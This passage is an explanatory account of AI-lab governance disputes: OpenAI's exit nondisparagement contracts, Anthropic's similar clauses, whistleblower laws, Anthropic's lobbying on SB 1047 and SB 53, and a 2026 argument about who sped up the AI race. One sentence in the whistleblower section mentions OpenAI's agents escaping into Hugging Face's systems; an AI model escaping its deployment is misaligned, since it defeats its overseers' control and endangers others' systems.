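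Five days later Piper described the process in more detail in Vox, using hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under OpenAI's papers, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their shares. In two cases, though, the company sent an agreement that expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, a representative replied that it had to be signed within seven days.

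When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which people can sell their shares in a private company for cash. This was nearly as effective as taking the shares, since he might have had to wait years for another way to sell them. It also let OpenAI truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

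The ban on mentioning the agreement did separate harm. Outsiders who know that former staff can't speak freely can discount their silence, but because this agreement was secret, they could easily assume that people who left quietly had left content. Anyone who asked former OpenAI staff whether it was a good place to work on safety might have been relying on answers from people who were not allowed to criticize the company.

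### One refusal

Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign the nondisparagement agreement. The shares at stake were worth about $2 million, according to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He told LessWrong users that the shares made up at least 85% or so of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the ordinary duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise the company but not publish its secrets.

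Some people in the discussion asked the usual effective altruist question of whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by keeping his shares and giving the money away. One answered that someone who has agreed never to criticise a leading lab should probably not hold a senior position in AI safety, especially in policy, so by signing he would have given up a career in the field as well as his freedom to criticise OpenAI. He himself didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

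Kokotajlo's refusal to sign soon looked well worth what he gave up. Within about five weeks of his departure becoming public, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from the nondisparagement clause. He doesn't deserve all the credit, because Piper's articles also depended on people who took some risk to leak documents. But a contract that forbids signers to mention it works only while everyone signs, so the first public refusal did much more good than a later one would have.

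### OpenAI's reversal

On 18 May Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

Piper's second article made these statements hard to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held employees' shares. Those documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its sole discretion and decide who could take part in share sales. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Fortune (2025) reported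 that Todor Markov, one of the researchers who left in 2024, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and that it was releasing them from the nondisparagement clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for agreements that bound both sides. On LessWrong, some people wondered whether Anthropic's founders, who had left senior jobs at OpenAI, were still under such an agreement. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in future share sales, though a spokesperson said former staff had always been able to sell at the same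 price and this was unlikely to change.

### Anthropic's version

Soon afterwards, Oliver Habryka wrote in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which it had threatened anyone's vested shares.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied nondisparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He wrote that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

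McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. This looked like a straightforward lie to Habryka, because the agreements he knew of had explicitly forbidden people from mentioning them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 confirmed having signed an unambiguous one. This person guessed that McCandlish hadn't known about it, and didn't think Anthropic had acted all that badly. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having used confidential agreements. It released the former employee from the agreement completely, but said it would continue to honour agreements that bound both sides.

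A start-up founder defended the terms as boilerplate, since both severance templates they had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, included a ban on criticism and a confidentiality clause. Someone who refused to sign such a template would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned, which gives a company much less leverage than OpenAI had. Another person who had left Anthropic, in June 2023, said the company had never offered them such an agreement.

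Anthropic's practice was clearly milder than OpenAI's, and less was at stake. But Anthropic began to change its contracts only after OpenAI's had become a scandal, and told the public only after Habryka's post. Many of its staff had joined because they thought it would be more careful than an ordinary company, but in this case it had copied ordinary corporate practice.

During the discussion, an Anthropic employee also tested the company's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy. Reports went either to McCandlish, then the officer in charge of the policy, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei was the director responsible. A reader pointed out that a complaint about Dario Amodei would go to his sister. The employee thought Daniela Amodei would handle it fairly, but agreed to suggest adding another director.

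### Silenced, outvoted and indispensable

Critics of working with labs saw the Superalignment team as strong evidence for their view. The chief scientist led it and OpenAI had publicly promised it resources, but it still couldn't get the chips. If that team couldn't steer OpenAI, they reasoned, a new recruit to a safety team there was unlikely to. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold cited the broken promise and the exit contracts when he asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's jobs. One rationalist critic also suspected that the contracts had helped Altman survive his dismissal, because former staff who might have supported the board's complaint about his honesty were bound to keep quiet. Nobody can check this, but the board didn't explain itself, and those former staff might have explained what it left out.

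The same critic warned anyone hoping to follow Kokotajlo's example that most people won't. Piper's finding that most former employees gave in supports the warning. Someone who takes a job planning to blow the whistle is predicting how they will behave with years of savings at risk.

Defenders of engagement can reply that nearly all of the evidence against OpenAI came from insiders, including Kokotajlo, Leike, Kahn's sources and the people who leaked the contracts. Piper could not have written her articles without people like them. Although they didn't get the team its computing power, they did get the contracts changed.

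Departing safety researchers could also move to another lab. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and continued his alignment research there, so OpenAI lost one of its strongest researchers to a company he trusted more. Fear of such losses should in principle make a lab treat its safety staff better, but OpenAI's behaviour suggests it had little such fear. The staff revolt of November 2023 had brought Altman back, but when much of the safety staff left the following year, the company absorbed their work into other teams. In the view of Nate Soares and Joe Rogero, a safety researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another is still taking part in the AI race.

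The episode is weaker evidence about labs in general than either side might like. Sutskever had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive, so his team may have suffered for reasons that would not apply to a safety team whose leader had the chief executive's support. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated safety if people like Leike had never worked there. Before May 2024, though, many people were plainly wrong to treat the absence of public complaints from former staff as mild evidence in a lab's favour.

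### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among those who signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

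They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do little to oversee them, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and most of the risks the signatories feared were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

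- no agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no retaliation through a critic's vested shares
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, since it lets employees decide when the other channels have failed. The signatories conceded that staff should first use a proper anonymous process where one exists. The letter gave no example of a specific danger that anyone had covered up. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, which is an accusation about priorities. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories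 had nothing more specific to report or whether their duty of confidentiality kept them from reporting it.

California turned part of this into law with SB 53 in 2025. Companies must tell staff about their rights every year and provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risks. They must also send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The signatories had also wanted an anonymous route to regulators and independent experts.

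The law is also narrower than its early drafts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from its protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited which employees qualify. A safety risk counts only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Leike's complaints about computing power and priorities would have been hard to fit under that definition.

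Congress has considered a broader rule. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but it was still a proposal in August 2026.

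They give two examples of what staff face in the meantime. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The second example is the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government.

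## Anthropic and California's SB 1047

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 grew out of a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic had asked the legislature to change SB 1047, won many of the changes, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's supporters still disagree about whether Anthropic made it easier to pass or only weakened it.

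### The bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had met people at salons in the city who were worried about AI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that one of his own former girlfriends had also explained the danger to Wiener. Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that mainly wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

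The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and any others expected to perform equally well. That threshold is a hundred times the one at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it would make it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a weapon such as a germ or a nuclear bomb, or to do $500 million of damage by attacking critical infrastructure. The definition also included models that would do that much damage by themselves through conduct that would be criminal in a person.

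A developer who could rule this out had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down completely. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, the developer could not start training the model or release it once trained. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule for itself six months earlier, in its responsible scaling policy.

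The bill would have let California's attorney general enforce these requirements in court. Fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding wages, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. By the summer, Wiener had limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### "Support if amended"

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if the legislature made every change it listed, and said it "may or may not" support a version with only some of them.

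Anthropic accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that companies building the most expensive models should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. But it didn't want officials to judge the quality of a plan, or fine a company over it, before anything had gone wrong. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company argued that a new state office with no experience building frontier models could easily choose the wrong rules.

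Anthropic proposed that the bill rely on liability instead. A developer would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could sue only if the plan was missing, if the company ignored it or lied about it, or if disaster was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company whose poor plan had contributed to it would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic pointed out that no court would blame a laptop maker for what a terrorist did with a laptop, because the maker can't prevent the misuse. A developer can train an AI to refuse, so it owes a duty that the laptop maker doesn't.

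Liability works badly for the largest disasters. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, one commenter imagined a developer worth $5 billion. It could pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it careful, but it couldn't pay for $400 billion. If it ran a 1% risk of the larger disaster, the expected damage would be $4 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be only $50 million, because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $50 million on prevention, even if $1 billion would remove the risk entirely. The commenter preferred rules like those for nuclear plants, which pay penalties for unsafe practices even when nothing goes wrong. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance.

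The objection is even stronger for the disaster MIRI fears, human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. The post argued that Anthropic had not asked for the changes one would expect from a company mainly worried about existential risk. But it also expressed uncertainty about whether the original bill would do more good than harm, and predicted that the amended bill would have much less effect in either direction.

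### What the legislature changed

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he worked before joining Encode AI and challenging Amodei in 2026. His list and Anthropic's account show what happened to the company's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
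| Sharply limit lawsuits before any harm | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, but the attorney general can still seek a court order earlier |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when a court assigns blame | Accepted. Developers also have to take "reasonable care", where they previously had to give "reasonable assurance" |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but an existing agency takes over its main duties and writes binding rules for auditors |
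| Publish safety plans instead of filing them with the Division | Accepted, with redactions. The attorney general can demand the full text |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Accepted |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a penalty | Accepted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Rejected |
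| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report lies about a safety plan or failure to follow it | Mostly rejected, though contractors' duties became lighter |

The first change mattered most. The earlier text would have let the state fine a company for a hopeless safety plan. After the amendment, the state could seek only a court order against such a company unless an accident had occurred or danger was imminent. The bill still required outside audits, but companies did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

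On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version of the bill was "halfway" between the original and the one it had proposed. It believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing else stopped them from misleading the public. It also doubted that Congress would act in time, because it expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years.

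The amendments to SB 1047 met Anthropic more than halfway. The company lost on identity checks, reporting deadlines and most of the whistleblower rules, but it got most of what it wanted on enforcement, its central concern. Its July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line, while the subject line of its August letter gave no position.

### Passable or weaker?

The bill's backers were mostly polite about the amendments, though sponsors trying to get a bill signed have little reason to complain in public about its contents. In Zeff (2024), *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said he believed they had met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. When the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, Calvin praised "months of constructive engagement" in a statement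 from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

The founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had wanted the bill to cover training data, were blunter, complaining that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog" (Eleveld and Jaisimha 2024, *California SB 1047*). The LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* objected that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Another rationalist liked the August letter and thought its concerns were fair, but wished Anthropic had endorsed the bill and suspected that a conflict of interest was part of the reason it hadn't.

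The harshest account, a long critique on the EA Forum, relies partly on anonymous sources. It claims that Anthropic first tried to kill the bill and gave ground only because its staff objected. It also repeats Max Tegmark's complaint that Anthropic's amendments touched the work of many committees, each of which could have had another chance to block the bill. The Assembly passed the bill less than two weeks after the amendments, so this did not happen. Outsiders can't check the claim about the staff, but the July letter shows that Anthropic was prepared to withhold its support.

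The best argument for Anthropic is that the concessions helped the bill get the votes it needed, but they did not win over the main opponents. On 19 August House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for improving the bill and told the Assembly's speaker that it still had "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the US Chamber of Commerce and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed. Nobody knows whether the Assembly would have passed the earlier text, so the claim that Anthropic made the bill passable is plausible but unproven. The amended text is clearly weaker.

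Anthropic also contributed by contradicting its competitors. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. Opponents had called the bill both a plot by big AI companies to shut out smaller ones and a crushing burden on anyone who built AI. Anthropic made the second charge harder to believe when it told the governor that the cost of complying was "feasible".

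### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI also objected in August. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that national rules would be better than "a patchwork of state laws", according to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz was baffled that OpenAI was at the same time backing another state bill, which would require companies to label AI-generated content.

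William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, responded to the company in a letter to Newsom and the legislature's leaders, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They argued that the bill mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. They cited Anthropic's doubts about Congress and wrote that OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses", while Anthropic had raised specific concerns and then come to view the bill more favorably. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested but still used it as their example of good conduct.

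In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. They went further in supporting the bill than any of their employers had, and their statement is good evidence that safety-minded staff at a lab can be useful to people outside it. Among the owners of large developers, only Elon Musk of xAI plainly endorsed the bill.

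### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation.

Alexander thought nobody sincerely held the first objection, because the bill's opponents had spent months demanding that it leave small models alone. He blamed lobbying by wealthy technology investors close to Newsom, though this is his interpretation of the governor's motives. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

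If Newsom meant what he wrote, Anthropic's amendments were irrelevant to his decision, since none of them concerned small models. The company had even praised the bill for largely sparing smaller developers. If Alexander is right about the lobbying, the concessions failed to win over the opponents whose lobbying mattered. Either way, the bill's supporters gave up much of its enforcement, and it still did not become law.

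After the veto, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing a much larger AI bill. The policy writer Dean Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into smaller parts and seek agreement on each. Wiener's next bill was closer to Ball's advice.

### SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they choose what it contains. They must also report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

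This closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which were a published plan and penalties for dishonesty about it. Companies must report most incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for. The third part, liability after a catastrophe, is missing, although Anthropic had called it the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if companies only had to be transparent, they could adopt very weak plans and face little except public disapproval.

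SB 53 does somewhat better, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the framework rules cover. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last of these amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI asked Newsom that year to hold labs only to federal standards. Anthropic clearly helped this bill. The public record gives no reason to blame the company for the cuts, since the committee lists it as a supporter and says legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents.

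Anthropic's account of SB 1047 had changed, however. It now wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the bill, but in August 2024 it had told Newsom that the bill left the details of each safety plan up to the company. The criticism fits the version Anthropic had opposed in July much better than the one Newsom vetoed.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A defender replied that the bill applied only to firms that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* judged that New York's bill might have withstood the industry's lobbying better than California's.

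### The federal draft

Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, which led to Calvin's exchange with Amodei. The leak left some safety advocates "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2024 Anthropic had defended state action because Congress was too slow, while OpenAI had wanted federal rules instead of state ones. The draft would have overridden so much state law that it moved Anthropic towards OpenAI's old position.

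Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put its existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it would eventually like. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that everyone in politics takes a circulated bill as a statement of what its author wants. A company that opens with a compromise has nothing left to concede. The problem was new because Anthropic wrote the 2026 draft itself, whereas in 2024 Wiener and the sponsors wrote the first draft of SB 1047 and Anthropic bargained it down.

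In December 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post translated by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said that on SB 1047 and SB 53 Anthropic had pursued the strictest workable rules that were politically possible, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for this. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the federal draft as something like a finished bill, and that its clause on state law was too broad. He wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

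The 2024 letters only partly support him. Anthropic asked for two things that could have made SB 1047 stronger, public safety plans and shared liability for misuse. Nearly all the other changes it requested loosened the bill, and it presented them as improvements rather than concessions needed to win votes. It argued that enforcement before any harm had occurred was wrong for such a young field.

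The law Amodei outlined in November 2026 would let the government act before any harm occurs. This is not necessarily a reversal, because Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that stricter, more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, which would be 2026 or 2027. A LessWrong commenter had already argued that if powerful AI was only two or three years away, the state needed to start building its regulator at once, because that would take another two or three years. The Frontier Model Division would have started that work, but Anthropic had asked the legislature to remove it from the bill.

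## The April 2026 dispute over who sped up the race

In April 2026, some of the best-known people in AI safety argued about whether rationalists and effective altruists had themselves created the race that many of them now wanted to slow. This question was older than the fight over SB 1047, which was about how one lab used its influence.

The dispute began when Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own opinion, said that effective altruism's overall effect on existential risk from AI was only about 55% likely to have been positive. Someone asked what harm it had done. Bensinger later explained that he had written his answer as a quick follow-up, then made it a separate post on X so that it wouldn't be hidden in the thread. Readers therefore saw the criticism without the 55%. Scott Alexander replied at length, and the argument spread to LessWrong, where Oliver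 Habryka was upset enough to consider giving up his work.

### Bensinger's charges

Bensinger thought it was obvious that EA had been a major early source of money and talent for "two of the leading AI companies burning the commons", by which he plainly meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of his post was about effective altruists' habits of mind. He thought they tended to choose their words for effect instead of simply reporting what they believed, and to appeal to humility when they wanted to dismiss an unwelcome view.

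Bensinger attributed a "strange and perverse" set of attitudes to Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" (people around Open Philanthropy). The most important concerned the burden of proof. He said they would keep building AI unless someone proved that alignment was intractable, but would assume that governments couldn't coordinate unless someone proved that they could. Both rules favor continuing. He argued that engineers do the opposite and put the burden on the builder, so a bridge's designer has to show that it will stand.

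Bensinger usually doubts that people who worsened the race made much difference, because somebody else might have done the same. But he thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists because they have an unusual combination of traits. He suspected that a typical scientist in their place would have been worse at political games and more willing to admit fear. He also thought that governments and the public are quick to ban technologies that scare them, and that effective altruists had talked themselves out of this sensible reaction.

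### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the description was untrue. Karnofsky and Amodei had both given alarming estimates in public, and Amodei had said he wished there were five to ten more years before powerful AI. Alexander added that nobody had ever successfully banned anything as valuable and as far advanced as AI, so a long list of other bans proved little.

He then turned the accusation on MIRI, calling it "directly responsible for all of our current problems". MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. It had told ambitious people that AI would be enormously powerful and then destroy the world, and he thought investors had paid more attention to the first claim.

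Alexander also imagined what would have happened if everyone had followed MIRI's advice. Nobody would have founded Anthropic, and no safety-minded people would have joined labs. The leaders of the race would be xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and their alignment teams would do little more than stop chatbots from saying bad words. Jan Leike would have no large computing budget for alignment, and no head of a leading lab would be urging policymakers to take the danger seriously. The world would have gained perhaps two years. Alexander considered these worthless because, in his view, the time that matters is between the world recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and slower progress would have delayed both equally.

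He wanted people to try many desperate strategies at once, and said he felt "like a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". He later wrote an essay against the view that careful labs should stop alone. A LessWrong commenter used a game from economics to explain why each side might sincerely feel cheated. Two players each name the share of a pie they want, and they get it if the shares add up to no more than 100%. Otherwise both get nothing. An even split is stable, but so is a split of 35 and 65, and the rules don't specify which is fair. A player who thinks the even split is fair will see a partner who holds out for 65 as a defector, and the partner will see the demand for 50 the same way.

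In his answer to Alexander, Bensinger repeated that he thought EA's net effect was probably positive, though he was highly uncertain. His main complaint was about candour. Amodei had given his 25% estimate only when someone asked him on stage, and when addressing lawmakers he had called long-term risks "abstract and distant", although he expected very powerful AI within years. Bensinger conceded that Anthropic warned people a great deal compared with an ordinary company, but he thought a company that endangers everyone should meet a much higher standard.

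Bensinger also recalled that when MIRI privately doubted OpenAI in its early days, people told MIRI that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was untrustworthy. He saw the same reasoning in the support for Anthropic. A lab can be slightly better than its rivals and still be nowhere near good enough, and he thought the people around Open Philanthropy had a poor record of telling the difference.

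### What Open Philanthropy's staff believed

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who posts as Buck according to his profile, wrote the longest early comment on LessWrong. He said both men were confused about who believed what. He knows many of the people who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, including Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and he guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to them about any of this. He went one by one through the attitudes Bensinger had described.

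| Attitude | Open Philanthropy's AI researchers | Anthropic's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Good scientists don't speculate about dangers they can't yet observe | Wrong. They had been working through such dangers in detail for years | A reasonable summary |
| Sceptics must prove that alignment will fail, and optimists must prove that governments can coordinate | Wrong | A somewhat reasonable accusation |
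| Worried people should coordinate to play down their fears | Wrong. He had never felt any such pressure from them | Mostly wrong, since they don't see themselves as coordinating with other safety people |

Shlegeris believed that Amodei puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and that the Open Philanthropy researchers generally put it higher. This is compatible with Amodei's better-known 25%, which covers everything that could go very badly. Alexander thinks Amodei sees a pretty high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. But it means that Alexander's quotation didn't establish his point, because a person can be very worried about AI and still think that MIRI's particular fear is unlikely to come true. Shlegeris found Amodei's position on AI takeover indefensible.

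Other evidence supports Shlegeris on Open Philanthropy. After Yudkowsky implied that effective altruists soften their views to suit polite company, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He said that he could not speak for the institution, which had no single view, but that he had held a grim view since 2010 of what happens if anyone builds superintelligence. In December 2025, in the EA Forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Toby Ord objected to Yudkowsky's related criticism of what effective altruists at Oxford had believed. Ord looked up the forecasts that eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had made in 2017. Their median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2024 to 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, which looks like a rather good forecast in 2026.

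Bensinger had also misread Ord's colleague Will MacAskill. After MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger thought he was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris explained that MacAskill thought the companies were reckless and put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, a risk he considered far too high. Shlegeris said people at MIRI often mistake "this will probably be fine because of Y" for a claim that some plan Y guarantees success.

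Bensinger apologised for conflating Amodei's current views with tendencies he saw in EA as a whole, and said he was unsure how to divide the blame among Open Philanthropy, Oxford and MIRI. Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had assumed that several of its communications staff were stating MIRI's position, and Yudkowsky had told him they were not.

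Habryka thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people. Almost none of the researchers Shlegeris listed still worked at the funder. Habryka argued that Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, and probably also Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Together they held an enormous share of the authority in EA. He had come to believe that people a level below them were more reasonable, but that their opinions had surprisingly little effect on priorities.

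Shlegeris answered that the leaders Habryka named disagreed with one another too. He doubted that Berger expected vastly superhuman AI soon, or that Amodei believed intelligence far above the human level would bring large gains. If he is right, Bensinger's first attitude doesn't describe them accurately either, because it starts from that expectation.

Habryka's stronger evidence was about money. He accused Open Philanthropy of withdrawing funds from almost everyone who campaigned as openly as MIRI does, and said its decisions punished people whose public statements didn't suit Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor. Shlegeris called this a poor summary, though he was sorry that the funder had stopped supporting Lightcone, Habryka's own organisation. Habryka has an obvious grievance, but his distinction is useful, because a funder can employ researchers who are very frightened of AI and still decline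 to fund people who express that fear in ways it dislikes.

### How much time did the labs cost?

Both accusations assume that people in these movements made powerful AI arrive sooner, and Habryka once shared this assumption. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) attributes to him and Ben Pace a passage saying that both communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably had a large effect on timelines, the number of years until such AI exists.

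Alexander's charge against MIRI has some support. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped the company reach Thiel. Bensinger denied that MIRI had set off the deep learning boom, and thought any effect it had on the pace of AI was small. He called the story a myth that suits Altman, and said that fear of hastening AI had constrained nearly everything he wrote in 13 years at MIRI. Bensinger is probably right about deep learning as a whole, which had Google's money behind it, but Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's start is harder to dismiss.

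One LessWrong commenter pointed out that much of the early excitement came from Nick Bostrom's book, which MIRI did not write, and that people who pride themselves on strategy are creating the same kind of excitement now. The commenter's examples included *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write.

Alexander and Bensinger each make an accusation that is hard to reconcile with their other beliefs. If a couple of years make no difference, as Alexander says, then MIRI did little harm by helping DeepMind and OpenAI start a couple of years early. If those years mattered, then the people who gave OpenAI money and staff did harm too. Bensinger plays down MIRI's help for DeepMind but calls Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster, even though DeepMind probably had fewer alternatives to Thiel in 2010 than OpenAI had to Open Philanthropy in 2017.

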